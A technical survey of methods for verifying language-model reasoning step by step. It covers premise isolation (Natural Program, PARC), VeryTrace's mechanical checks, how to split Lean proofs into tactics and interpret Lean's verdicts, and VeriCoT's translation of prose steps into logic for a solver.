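When GPT-3.5 checked whole chains of reasoning, it approved almost all of them. Checking each step against only its cited premises raised accuracy to 69% overall and to 84% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Ling and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing irrelevant statements. Accuracy was 12 points higher with only the cited premises than with all statements, which supports their explanation. The worked example mattered just as much. Without it, checking steps against their cited premises was 53% accurate, barely better than checking whole chains.

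The method caught only 6% of faulty examples on Last Letters, a task in which the model joins the last letters of a list of words. Ling and colleagues suggest that this is because each step depends on all the earlier ones, so the minimal set of premises includes nearly everything and isolating the step removes very little.

They also used the checker to choose answers. GPT-3.5 wrote ten solutions to each problem, the checker discarded every solution with a failed step, and the system chose the most common answer among the rest. For each step, the checker sampled three judgements and took the majority. If no solution survived, the system could answer "unknown". This method slightly lowered final-answer accuracy compared with choosing the most common answer among all ten solutions.

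On 91.6% of GSM8K problems, the vote had a margin of more than two, so filtering was unlikely to change the result. On the rest, 49.4% of solutions had the right answer. The checker discarded 46.2% of those but only 40.6% of the solutions with wrong answers, which reduced the share of right answers among the remaining solutions to about 47%. Yet 76.3% of the discarded solutions with right answers did contain faulty reasoning, so the checker was mostly correct to reject them.

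Ling and colleagues also trained smaller checkers on GPT-3.5's verdicts. They collected 2,000 steps, taking approved steps from solutions with right answers and rejected steps from solutions with wrong ones. Training raised the accuracy of the open model Vicuna-13B from 57% to 66%, mainly by making it stricter. It rejected 74% of faulty examples, up from 29%, but accepted 58% of valid ones, down from 84%.

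### Recovering the premises afterwards

Natural Program works only if the model writes its solution in that format. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) instead have a model add premise citations to an ordinary solution. The result is a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC.

They define the premises $P_i$ of a step $s_i$ by two conditions. Let $F(s_i \mid P)=1$ mean that $P$ contains enough to verify the step, and 0 that it does not:

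$$\text{Verifiability:}\quad F(s_i \mid P_i)=1$$
$$\text{Minimality:}\quad F(s_i \mid P_i \setminus \{s_j\})=0 \ \text{ for every } s_j \in P_i$$

In the tank problem, #2 and #5 are the premises of #6. Without #5, a checker could not tell whether 24 was the right number to add, and including #1 would break minimality because the tank's volume is irrelevant to the total loss. A wrong step can have premises too, since premises only need to be enough for a checker to tell whether the step is right. The minimal set isn't always unique. If a solution states Monday's loss twice, either statement can serve as the premise.

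The premise links turn the solution into a directed acyclic graph, with steps as nodes and an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it. The solutions in the study averaged 7.3 steps and 10.4 links, so a typical step used only one or two earlier statements.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared two ways for the model to find a step's premises, listing them all at once or judging each earlier step separately. With separate judgements, the number of queries grows with the square of the solution's length. This method was also less precise, because the model often marked indirect premises, such as the premise of a premise.

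To test the method, they built a dataset called PERL from 607 solutions to mathematics problems. It contains solutions with right or wrong answers, and right solutions into which GPT-4o had inserted errors. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and found problems with the premises in 4 and with the error labels in 5. The reference labels are therefore fairly reliable, though they come mostly from one model.

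Llama 3.1 70B found 96% to 98% of the reference premises, depending on the source of the problems. GPT-4o found 90% to 94%, while the small Qwen 2.5 7B found as few as 60%. Mukherjee and colleagues care most about recall, the share of reference premises found, because a missing premise makes a step impossible to verify, as in the altered #5 above, whereas an extra premise only gives the checker more to read.

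They report that this improved error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points over a model that sees the question and the whole solution so far. GPT-4o, for example, improved from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K. Weak models did not always benefit. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 60.2% to 54.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Giving the stronger models the reference premises instead of the ones they had found usually made little difference.

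On MATH solutions with right answers, though, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 98.6% to 91.8% for GPT-4o. A checker with little context reports more errors, including some that aren't there. Inserted errors were also much easier to find than natural ones. With PARC, GPT-4o scored 86.7% on the GSM8K solutions with inserted errors and 65.2% on those with natural errors, so tests that rely on inserted errors overstate how well the checker finds natural ones.

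### Accumulation errors

The links also allow an alternative to the first-error rule. PARC calls a step an accumulation error if it is valid in itself but at least one of its premises is incorrect. A step with its own mistake is a native error. Suppose the tank solution miscalculates Tuesday's loss and also works out how much water was left after Monday:

| Step | Cites | PARC label | First-error rule |
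|---|---|---|---|
| #5. Tuesday's loss is 2 × 12 = 26 litres | #2, #3 | native error | incorrect |
| #6. The total loss is 12 + 26 = 38 litres | #2, #5 | accumulation error | incorrect |
| #7. After Monday, 70 − 12 = 58 litres were left | #1, #2 | correct | incorrect |
| #8. At the end, 70 − 38 = 32 litres are left | #1, #4, #6 | accumulation error | incorrect |

The PARC labels separate the one step that needs correcting from the two that need recalculating, and they do not mark #7 as an error. They are more informative than the first-error rule whenever a solution has more than one line of argument. In PERL, o1-preview labelled 764 steps as native errors and 741 as accumulation errors, so about half the faulty steps were accumulation errors that a single error label would not distinguish from native ones.

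After the model has judged each step separately, a program follows the premise links to assign the accumulation label. Part of the headline gain therefore comes from the program. The improvement is larger for accumulation errors than for native ones. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o identified 13.2% of accumulation errors when it had to label them from the full context, and 44.9% with PARC. The share of native errors it identified rose only from 48.2% to 55.1%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share rose from 12% to 57.5% for accumulation errors and from 60.9% to 75.3% for native ones.

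The full-context model also had to choose among all the labels in one answer, whereas PARC used separate questions for arithmetic and logic. Isolation probably helped, but the experiment did not separate its effect from those of the simpler questions and the program that traced the links.

Extra premises are more harmful here than Mukherjee and colleagues suggest. If the model wrongly links #7 to #5, the program will label a sound step as an accumulation error. Llama 3.1 70B had 97% recall on MATH but only 70% precision, so about three in ten of its links were absent from the reference.

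### Mechanical checks for part of the argument

Natural Program and PARC leave the arithmetic to a language model, although a calculator would be more reliable. In *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026), a model translates the solution into a small formal language so that a program can check some of it.

VeryTrace keeps a record of the current value of every variable, called the state. A step $\sigma_t$ has a type, starts from a state $s_t$ and a set of cited premises $P_t$, and produces a new state and a claim $\varphi_{t+1}$:

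$$\sigma_t(\text{type}_t, s_t, P_t) = (s_{t+1}, \varphi_{t+1})$$

There are four types:

| Type | What the step contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | an expression such as `loss = 2 * monday`, and the new value | a program evaluates the expression |
| Assume | a premise from the problem's context | a model compares it with that context |
| Deduce | a claim, its premises and a named deduction pattern | a model judges whether the claim follows |
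| Conclude | the final answer | a model judges whether it follows from the earlier claims |

A program also checks that every cited premise comes from the problem or an earlier step. This check addresses a weakness of PRMs. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports that PRMs perform poorly on solutions with missing premises or shuffled steps, and suggests that they give too little weight to what came before. If someone moves #6 of the tank solution above #5, it cites a later step, and the program rejects it without understanding the sentence.

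The translation may also include constraints. Some must hold in every state, such as "the robot never enters a blocked square", and others only at the end. The program evaluates the constraints written as formulas, and a model judges the rest.

A translator given a faulty solution might leave out the constraint that the solution breaks. To prevent this, VeryTrace uses one model call to extract the facts, assumptions and constraints from the problem alone, and another to translate the reasoning. If the checks find an error, VeryTrace sends the original model the failed step and the reason it failed, and the model tries again, for up to five rounds.

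There are few deduction patterns. Modus ponens yields B from "if A then B" and A. Conjunction yields "A and B" from A and B. Transitivity yields $x=z$ from $x=y$ and $y=z$. Any other deduction counts as "direct deduction", which has no required form.

Suppose that in a story Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, and the solution concludes that Ann is Carl's grandmother. To use modus ponens, the translation must first state the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother. This makes the argument longer but lets the rule be checked. Direct deduction allows the conclusion without that rule, so the auditing model has to judge whether the conclusion follows, which is the same open question as in Natural Program.

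The fallback lets VeryTrace accept almost any argument, but it lacks the form that a mechanical check would need. Although a program could recognise a correct use of modus ponens from its shape, VeryTrace sends every deduction to a model. Systems such as VeriCoT instead translate deductions into logic for a solver. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the library lacks case analysis, induction and richer algebra, and that such reasoning may end up in coarse steps. A whole induction proof could then become one "direct deduction", as large as the units that single deductions were meant to replace.

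### What VeryTrace's results depend on

Zhong and colleagues tested VeryTrace on 30 problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, on plans for moving a robot through a grid, and on CLUTRR, a set of stories about family relationships. The clearest comparison uses Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking in every role. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Method | AIME 2025 | Robot planning | CLUTRR |
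|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 83.3 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
| Natural Program | 83.3 | 68.3 | 58.3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 86.7 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| VeryTrace | 90.0 | 89.3 | 70.0 |

Chain-of-Verification has the model write questions about its own draft and use the answers to correct it. VeryTrace did much better than this method on planning, where the state and constraints have an exact form, but no better on family relationships. On AIME, VeryTrace solved only two more problems than ordinary reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B improved more, from 3.3% to 26.7%, but the stronger Qwen model did the translating and auditing in that test, so some of the improvement may come from Qwen's feedback.

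Experiments that removed parts of the system support the same conclusion. When a model did the mechanical checks instead of the program, the AIME score fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, the same as with ordinary reasoning. The score also fell from 82% to 77% on the largest planning grids and from 69.4% to 67.9% on CLUTRR. The program had handled only 2.8% of computation checks and 0.8% of constraint checks on CLUTRR, compared with 80.7% of computation checks on AIME.

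Extracting the context separately raised the score on a set of small planning problems to 94.7%, from 88.4% with direct translation. It changed the AIME score by one problem and slightly lowered the CLUTRR score.

Zhong and colleagues also tested the verifier without the repair loop, on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions. It wrongly accepted 9.7% of faulty solutions and wrongly rejected 11.4% of correct ones. These rates compare well with GPT-3.5's in 2023, but the problems were grade-school level and the verifier used a much stronger model.

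### Premise isolation with newer models

GPT-3.5 was easily distracted, so the case for isolation may be weaker now. The Natural Program row above gives some indirect evidence. The format still improved the newer Qwen model's scores on planning and family relationships, but not on AIME, and Chain-of-Verification, which doesn't require premise citations, did better on all three. However, these scores measure final answers, which Ling and colleagues had shown don't necessarily improve with better checking.

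Developers still use the technique. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing reasoning errors, has GPT-5 find the minimal premises of each step. *Graph of Verification* (2025) is less strict and may also give its checker other statements that have already passed, if they are likely to help. This seems sensible for stronger models, which can ignore an irrelevant line more easily than they can supply a missing one.

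*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, mapped the structure of 1,260 solutions, or 247,700 steps, from five models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged each step in the mathematics and science solutions and was given only the step's premises and their own premises as context. The researchers inspected 153 of the errors it reported and found that 61.4% were clearly errors, 19.0% were somewhat wrong and 19.6% were not errors. That is respectable for long, messy reasoning. But they did not run the same judge with the full context, so the result shows that judging steps in isolation is workable with a recent model, not that it is better.

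The length of reasoning traces is a practical reason to keep it. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, averaged 456 steps per AIME problem, while the average number of links into a step stayed between 1.3 and 2.0 across models and tasks. Sending the judge hundreds of earlier steps to assess one inference is wasteful, even if its accuracy doesn't suffer. Finding the links is also expensive. Lee and colleagues spent about $2,600 on annotation, or roughly $2 per solution. Their best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.65 against human annotations. Their task was harder than PARC's because the model had to choose among 14 kinds of link.

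Steps with citations still need to be checked. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had ten models answer questions from supplied texts and cite their sources at each step. In the test set, 49.5% of the solutions with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. They chose the test solutions because model judges had disagreed about them, so the figure may not hold for typical output. One common failure was attaching a fact from the text to the wrong person or thing, which is easy to miss because the source exists and the citation looks fine.

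The rule that every step must pass causes more problems in long reasoning. If a checker has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each valid deduction, it will pass 87% of valid chains with seven deductions but less than 2% of those with 200. Many sentences in long reasoning aren't deductions. Lee and colleagues found that between 24% and 51% of the errors reported by one leading PRM were on plans or reflections, such as "let's try another method", which can't be true or false. A proof by contradiction starts from a deliberately false assumption, and PARC's rule would label everything that follows from it an accumulation error.

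Models also make many mistakes that their final answers don't depend on. In the reasoning models that Lee and colleagues studied, 79.6% of faulty steps had no path to a final answer, 6.0% led to a right answer and 14.4% to a wrong one. One remedy is to require only the steps that the final answer depends on to be valid. But a single missing link between steps can then exempt the step that made the answer wrong. Lee and colleagues inspected 30 errors that appeared to be unused and found that 10% of them appeared so because of a missing link.

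## Splitting a Lean proof into tactics and reading the verdicts

In a prose argument, a model has to work out what each step relies on, and missing a dependency can change the verdict. Lean tracks these dependencies itself, because the proof state lists the hypotheses available for each open goal.

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, Lean's parser turns a file's text into a syntax tree. Elaboration works out what each command means, runs the tactics and translates everything into a simple core language. The kernel, a small program that checks expressions in that language, then accepts or rejects the result. During elaboration, Lean also saves the proof state at each point in a side table, the info trees, so that an editor can display it. A program that collects proof data can read the same table, but only during elaboration, because the stored theorem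 contains no trace of its tactics, according to *LoVeXX ALookUnderTheHood Demo*, a set of course notes from Brown University.

What Lean does store is a proof term, an expression in the core language that the tactics have built piece by piece. Kripner, Šustr and Straka (2025), in *LeanTree*, describe open goals as holes in this term. A tactic fills a hole, sometimes with an expression that has new holes in it, and the proof is complete when no holes remain. Here is a short example:

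```lean
example (x : ℕ) (h : x = 1 ∨ x = 2) : x < 3 := by
  cases h
  case inl h1 =>
    rw [h1]
    norm_num
  case inr h2 =>
    rw [h2]
    norm_num
```

The hypothesis `h` is that $x$ is 1 or 2. The tactic `cases` splits it into its two possibilities, and each `case` selects one of them and names its hypothesis. Then `rw` replaces $x$ with its value, and `norm_num` checks the numerical inequality.

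| After | Open goals |
|---|---|
| the start | $x<3$, given $x=1$ or $x=2$ |
| `cases h` | $x<3$, given $x=1$; and $x<3$, given $x=2$ |
| `rw [h1]` | $1<3$; and $x<3$, given $x=2$ |
| first `norm_num` | $x<3$, given $x=2$ |
| `rw [h2]` | $2<3$ |
| second `norm_num` | none |

### Finding the tactics and their errors

Kim and Yun split a proof and read its verdicts as follows:

1. Parse the proof and collect the tactics in its syntax tree.
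2. Sort them by where they start in the text, which is the order in which a language model writes them.
3. Run the proof in Lean and match each error message to a tactic.
4. Apply the first-error rule.

A program that collects every tactic finds seven in the example, because each `case` is a tactic that contains two others.

Suppose the model writes `rw [h2]` in the first branch, where no hypothesis has that name. Lean reports an error at that `rw` and skips the `norm_num` after it. It then continues to the second branch, because `case` closes its goal with a placeholder if the tactics inside it fail, as the Lean Language Reference's *The Tactic Language* explains. The second branch runs without errors.

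The error log lists neither the skipped `norm_num` nor the tactics in the second branch. Kim and Yun write that a tactic missing from the log has passed Lean's checks, but this is true only of tactics that Lean ran. The first-error rule prevents the skipped `norm_num` from counting as a success. It also marks the whole second branch as failed, although that branch correctly proves its case.

### Nested, combined and absent tactics

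Tactics can contain other tactics to any depth, because a `by` block can appear anywhere a term can (the Lean Language Reference's *Running Tactics*). In `have h2 : 2 * x = -10 := by linarith`, the `linarith` is inside the `have`. If `2 * x` is actually −12, `linarith` correctly fails and Lean reports the error there, but the mistake is in the statement that `have` introduces. A program that assigns the error only to the innermost tactic will penalise the choice of method when the claim was wrong.

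Calculation blocks raise the same question of what to count. A `calc` block looks much like the lines of an algebra solution, and each line carries its own proof:

```lean
example (x : ℚ) (h : x = 3) : (x + 1)^2 - x^2 = 7 := by
  calc (x + 1)^2 - x^2 = 2 * x + 1 := by ring
    _ = 7 := by linarith
```

This is one tactic if only the outermost counts, and three if `ring` and `linarith` count too.

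Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, rewrite proofs to make the units more even. They turn a nested block into a separate goal with its own tactics. Each line of a `calc` block becomes a `have`, with a final tactic to combine the results. They move the branches of `cases` and `induction` out of the tactic that created them, and they split `rw [a, b, c]` into three rewrites. Their tool then replays each rewritten proof in Lean and discards any it can't verify.

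The tool now discards 9.53% of the tactic proofs in Mathlib. The 2025 version discarded 23.0%, and more than a quarter of those problems came from `calc` and `conv` (a mode for rewriting one part of an expression). The current version yields 92,927 proofs with about 287,000 steps, or roughly three per proof.

Combined tactics are harder to split. In `cases n <;> cases m`, the second `cases` runs on every goal that the first one produces, and the whole line fails if the second fails on any of them. When `n` and `m` are natural numbers, the line leaves four goals. By contrast, `try linarith` succeeds even if `linarith` fails. The failure leaves no error message, so a program that reads the log will count a tactic that did nothing as correct.

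Many Lean proofs contain no tactics because the writer gives the proof term directly, so splitting them into tactics yields no steps. According to *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026), 55.1% of Mathlib's theorems have proofs of this kind. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) recovers intermediate states from such terms by reading Lean's record of the elaboration, which is easier than converting the terms into equivalent tactics.

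### What "no error" certifies

If a tactic succeeds on a goal $G$ and leaves subgoals $G_1,\dots,G_n$, then proving all the subgoals proves $G$. That is the guarantee in the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*. In symbols, with each goal taken together with its hypotheses:

$$G_1\wedge\dots\wedge G_n \;\Rightarrow\; G$$

If there are no subgoals, the tactic has proved $G$. If there are some, its success does not show that any of them is true:

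```lean
example : 1 = 2 ∨ 2 = 2 := by
  left
```

To prove "A or B" it is enough to prove A, so `left` is sound and Lean accepts it. The remaining goal is $1=2$, which cannot be proved. Lean attaches its message about unsolved goals to the whole block, so `left` itself has no error. The tactic `right` would have left $2=2$, which one more tactic closes. A tactic can therefore be locally sound and still guarantee that the attempt fails.

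Tactics like `left` work backward from the goal, and even a sound one can leave a goal too strong to prove. One-way steps in algebra, such as squaring, work forward, so they can instead leave an equation too weak to determine the answer.

Closing one goal can also make another unprovable. Suppose a prover tries to show $2\le5$ by transitivity, which leaves the goals $2\le m$ and $m\le5$ with $m$ not yet chosen. Setting $m=7$ proves the first goal but makes the second false. Kripner and colleagues therefore keep goals that share an unknown value together, because a verdict on one alone would be misleading.

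Other sound tactics waste effort. In one run of NanoProof, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal that the prover had already met on the same path. When Kripner and Straka removed redundant tactics from finished proofs, 59% of those with more than one tactic became shorter.

Lean's strongest guarantee comes from the kernel, which checks the finished proof term. *Type Checking in Lean 4* treats tactics as code that need not be trusted, because the kernel will reject any bad term a faulty tactic produces. If the proof fails, there is no finished term to check, so the verdicts on its earlier tactics depend on the tactics' own code unless the surrounding software sends each piece to the kernel separately.

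Kripner and colleagues used Lean REPL, a program that lets other software run tactics one at a time. An older version did not send the results to the kernel, and it accepted 12 incorrect proofs from their prover, all for problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition and undergraduate mathematics. Lean REPL's developers changed it to check the entire term after every tactic, but it then rejected valid proofs that had split into branches, because each branch still contained the other's hole. Kripner and colleagues instead check only the part that the latest tactic added.

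### Placeholders

The tactic `sorry` closes any goal without proving it. It uses an axiom that, according to Lean's documentation, can prove anything. Lean responds to `sorry` with a warning (Mathlib Manual, *Control flow*), so a program that reads only error messages will count it as a successful tactic. Such a program may also penalise later tactics in the same block, which have no goal left to work on. Irving (2024) notes in *Minimally commenting out a branch of a proof*, a question on a Lean forum, that these tactics produce errors.

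The tactic `apply?` is a less obvious placeholder. It searches the library for useful lemmas to help someone who is still writing a proof, but in a finished proof it has the same effect as `sorry`. Kripner and colleagues found it in two published DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs of Putnam competition problems, both invalid, and now ban the tactic by default.

The Lean command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any introduced through earlier lemmas. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for proofs that may be designed to mislead, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The strictest check uses the tool comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement. A proof that passes establishes the statement as written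 in Lean, which may still differ from the one its author intended.

### How much reasoning one tactic holds

*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) observes that each tactic corresponds to one or more steps of an informal proof. The number of steps varies enormously:

| Tactic | What it does |
|---|---|
| `exact` | closes the goal with a given fact |
| `rw` | rewrites with a given equation |
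| `simp` | rewrites repeatedly, using a large library of tagged lemmas |
| `linarith` | looks for a combination of linear facts that gives a contradiction |
| `nlinarith` | adds products of known facts, then searches in the same way |
| `omega` | solves linear problems about whole numbers |
| `grind` | assumes the goal is false and derives consequences until it finds a contradiction |

*Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (2024) shows the five rewrites that one `simp` call replaces. A user normally sees only the result, although the variant `simp?` lists the lemmas it used. The lemmas that `simp` draws on also change as the library grows, so the same call may do something different, or fail, a year later.

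The gap can be much wider. *Lean Refactor* (2026) compares two proofs that $a-d=10$ for four whole numbers with product 8!, where $ab+a+b=524$, $bc+b+c=146$ and $cd+c+d=104$. One proof takes a few lines to show that $b\le525$, then try every possible value of $b$, running `simp_all` and `nlinarith` on hundreds of cases. The other takes over 130 lines to rewrite the equations in factored form, such as $(a+1)(b+1)=525$, and work out $b=20$, $a=24$, $c=6$ and $d=14$. Lean accepts both, but only the second gives a process supervisor any intermediate reasoning to examine.

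Proofs in Mathlib tend to use few tactics. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* counted 325,454 tactic steps and found a median of 2 per tactic proof, a mean of 4.1 and a maximum of 173. Of these proofs, 39.2% had only one step, so a verdict on that step was a verdict on the whole proof. The most common tactics were `rw` (16.9% of steps), `simp` (11.2%) and `exact` (10.4%). *Growing Mathlib* (2025) reports that `simp` takes about 14% of the time needed to compile the library, while all other tactics together take 7%. The two studies used different versions of Mathlib, but `simp` clearly accounts for a much larger share of tactic time than of tactic steps.

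A single call can replace the whole proof of a theorem. *Lean-auto* (2025), which connects Lean to automated provers, solved 36.6% of a set of Mathlib problems when paired with the prover Duper.

The number of symbols in a proof term depends heavily on which tactic built the term, so it may not be a fairer measure of size. *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025) compared three search tactics on problems they could solve in common. Canonical's terms were on average 18 times shorter than Aesop's and 251 times shorter than Duper's. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), which measures the size of AI-written proofs, therefore controls for the tactics that produced them.

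The uneven size of tactics also affects what an error means. When `rw` fails, the expression to be replaced is usually missing from the goal, whereas `linarith` can fail on a true claim because its search didn't find a proof. For example, `linarith` can't prove that $x\cdot x\ge0$, but `nlinarith` can. Time limits can also make correct proofs fail. Kim and Yun stopped checking a proof after 15 seconds, and when they tried a limit of 5 seconds, even fairly simple proofs often ran out of time.

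Metamath, an older proof language, avoids this unevenness by allowing only one kind of step. Each step names an axiom or an earlier theorem and substitutes expressions for its variables. For example, a step that cites modus ponens may substitute "$x=1$" and "$x<3$" for its two variables, which gives "$x<3$" from "$x=1$" and "$x=1\rightarrow x<3$". The checker confirms that the substituted premises match earlier lines and that the substitution obeys any restrictions on variables. It never searches, and every verdict is easy to interpret. However, a calculation that `norm_num` does in one call takes many steps, and a step can still cite a theorem with a long proof of its own.

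In Isar, the structured proof language of the proof assistant Isabelle, the writer states the intermediate results. A typical line is `have "2 * x = -12" using h1 by linarith`, which gives the claim, the premise and the method. Such lines are similar to the numbered deductions of Natural Program, but a proof assistant checks them. A reader can follow the claims without replaying the proof, which is difficult with a list of Lean tactics. However, the method at the end of the line may hide a long search. *IsaGraphLib* (2026), a library of verified graph algorithms, therefore reports the number of stated steps in its proofs separately from the automatic methods that close them.

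Lean users can write in much the same style with `have`. This seems the better compromise for process supervision, since it makes the claims explicit and still lets automation fill the small gaps. It works only if there is a limit on how large those gaps can be.

### From single tactics to whole proofs

A program that searches for proofs needs a set of moves, and proof steps were the obvious choice. Holophrasm, a 2016 prover for Metamath, used a neural network to suggest steps and searched the resulting tree. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-f treated choosing a step as text prediction, writing the next proof step from the current goal. Later systems applied the same idea to Lean, training on pairs of proof states and tactics.

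In *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a model proposes several tactics for a proof state, Lean runs them, and the program chooses one of the resulting states to explore next. The simplest version prefers states reached by tactics to which the model assigned a high probability. It rarely found long proofs, and its proofs averaged only 1.66 lines. Wu and colleagues then trained a second model, a critic, to estimate which states were closer to a finished proof, and the average rose to 4.44 lines. The critic helps estimate whether a sound tactic is useful, which Lean's verdicts don't show. Even so, 98.5% of the computing time went on problems that the system never solved.

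Whole-proof generation removes the search. The model reads the theorem and writes a complete proof, which Lean then checks. Any language model can do this without special software, but it has to work out for itself what each tactic will do to the goals. Kripner and colleagues measured the effect of this with Llemma-7B, a small mathematical model from 2023. It solved 9.6% of MiniF2F's test problems by writing whole proofs. Writing one tactic at a time, it solved 5.3% without seeing the proof state and 18.4% when it could see it, so the improvement over whole proofs came from seeing the state.

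Stronger models have since overcome this handicap. Kripner and Straka list Goedel-Prover-V2, a whole-proof system from 2025, at 88.1% on the same test and Seed-Prover, which makes heavy use of Lean's feedback, at 99.6%. Tactic search has also improved, with BFS-Prover-V2 reaching 95.1% using a large language model as its planner. The benchmark is now too easy to separate the best systems. NanoProof solved 50.8%, but with a small model trained from scratch on far less computing power. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether such searches can match large models when given equal computing power.

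Many recent provers combine the two approaches by writing a whole proof, reading Lean's errors and trying again. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this, and it solved 78.2% of the MiniF2F test with up to 128 attempts per problem.

In a search, Lean checks each tactic before the model writes the next one, and the program discards failures immediately, so no later step builds on them. Whole-proof generators have moved away from search and write all their tactics before they receive any verdict, so someone has to split the text afterwards, match errors to tactics and decide how to treat the tactics that Lean skipped.

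## Translating prose steps into logic and running a checker

Lean can only check arguments written in Lean, and most reasoning comes as prose. To check prose with a program, a system has a language model translate each step of a finished chain into a formula (autoformalization). A solver or prover then tests whether that formula follows from what is already established. In Natural Program, by contrast, a language model judges whether a step follows from its premises.

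*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with the question of whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document says that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent. One step of the answer is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.

### Looking for a counterexample

A step is entailed if it must be true whenever the established statements are true. It is contradicted if it must then be false. Otherwise it is neither. A solver such as Z3 answers a narrower question: as *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) explains, it looks for an assignment of values that makes a formula true. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) gets the three verdicts from two such searches, one with the step added to the established statements and one with its denial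 added:

| Established statements plus the step | Established statements plus its denial | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| possible | impossible | entailed |
| impossible | possible | contradicted |
| possible | possible | neither |
| impossible | impossible | the established statements conflict |

The second search looks for a counterexample, a situation in which everything established is true and the step is false. Suppose the solver is given that Charlie was born in 2005, that the current year is 2023, and that nobody's age exceeds the current year minus their birth year. A counterexample to "Charlie is at most 18" would require him to be 19 or older, but the rule limits his age to 2023 − 2005 = 18, so no counterexample exists and the step follows.

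If the step is "at most 15", an age of 17 is a counterexample, so the step does not follow. But an age of 10 fits both the rule and the step, so the step isn't contradicted either. Feng and colleagues write that their system would report an inconsistency here, but their own formulas give "neither". To refute the step, the solver also needs a lower limit, such as the rule that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one, which would make Charlie 17 or 18.

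A system that runs only the second search will miss the conflict described in the last row of the table. If the established statements conflict, no situation makes them all true, so there can be no counterexample and every step appears to follow. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) therefore accepts a claim as entailed only after the solver has found the context consistent. Solvers can also run out of time or return "unknown", especially on statements that begin "for all".

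### The benefits example in full

VeriCoT, the system that Feng and colleagues built, starts with nothing established and works through the chain in order. When a step is neither entailed nor contradicted, a language model proposes premises that might support it, drawn from the question, the document or common sense:

| Step | Premise added | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | the same statement | question |
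| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year | common sense |
| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | none needed | |

The third step translates as:

$$\forall x\;\big(\text{age}(x,2023)\le 18\;\wedge\;\exists y\,(\text{LivesWith}(x,y)\wedge\text{Parent}(y,x))\big)\rightarrow\text{Qualifies}(x)$$

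The premise from the document is the same formula with "< 21" in place of "≤ 18". Anyone 18 or younger is also under 21, so the narrower rule follows from the wider one.

The translator first tries to write each step as a formula using names it has already declared. After the first step it has a name for birth year but none for age, so it declares one and tries again, up to three times. A step is "untranslatable" if it still has no formula, a "contradiction" if it conflicts with the established statements, and "ungrounded" if the proposed premises don't entail it. The solver discards any proposed premise that conflicts with what is established. A second language model can then judge whether the document supports the premises attributed to it and whether the common-sense premises are acceptable. The chain passes only if every step passes.

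The solver receives only the parts of the document that the model supplies. According to one step in a puzzle about animals, the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of eating. As translated, this is false, because the puzzle also has the rabbit eating the dog. But the model had not supplied the fact about the rabbit, and VeriCoT reported the step as ungrounded instead of contradicted.

### How much the added premises carry

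Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on ProofWriter (puzzles made of short facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and SARA (questions about US tax law). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, did the translating. These are percentages, and the third row is a calculation from the published pass rates and accuracies:

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass | 45.2 | 25.3 | 15.2 |
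| Right answers among passing chains | 94.1 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| Right answers among failing chains | 61 | 80 | 79 |
| Chains that pass without generated premises | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

The paper calls the second row "precision", though it measures correct answers rather than correct reasoning. On ProofWriter, a pass is strong evidence that the answer is right. On BioASQ, a pass is only weak evidence, and the four-point gap could be due to chance because only about 86 chains passed.

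Without generated premises, fewer than one chain in thirty passes, even though this version of the test requires only inferences to be entailed. Steps that report a fact from the document or from common sense only have to be consistent with the rest. Most chains fail because ordinary prose leaves out the rules that connect its statements, for example that age depends on birth year.

A pass therefore means that the steps follow from premises a model added to make them follow. Charlie's first step passes because the model added the step itself as a premise. This is harmless here because the question states it, but the solver would accept an invented fact in the same way. Only the judge, which is also a language model, would reject a premise such as "the sky is purple", an example from Feng and colleagues. The weakest part of the argument therefore still depends on a language model. On SARA,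 the judge found 93.5% of the premises from the document supported but only 83.9% of the common-sense ones acceptable.

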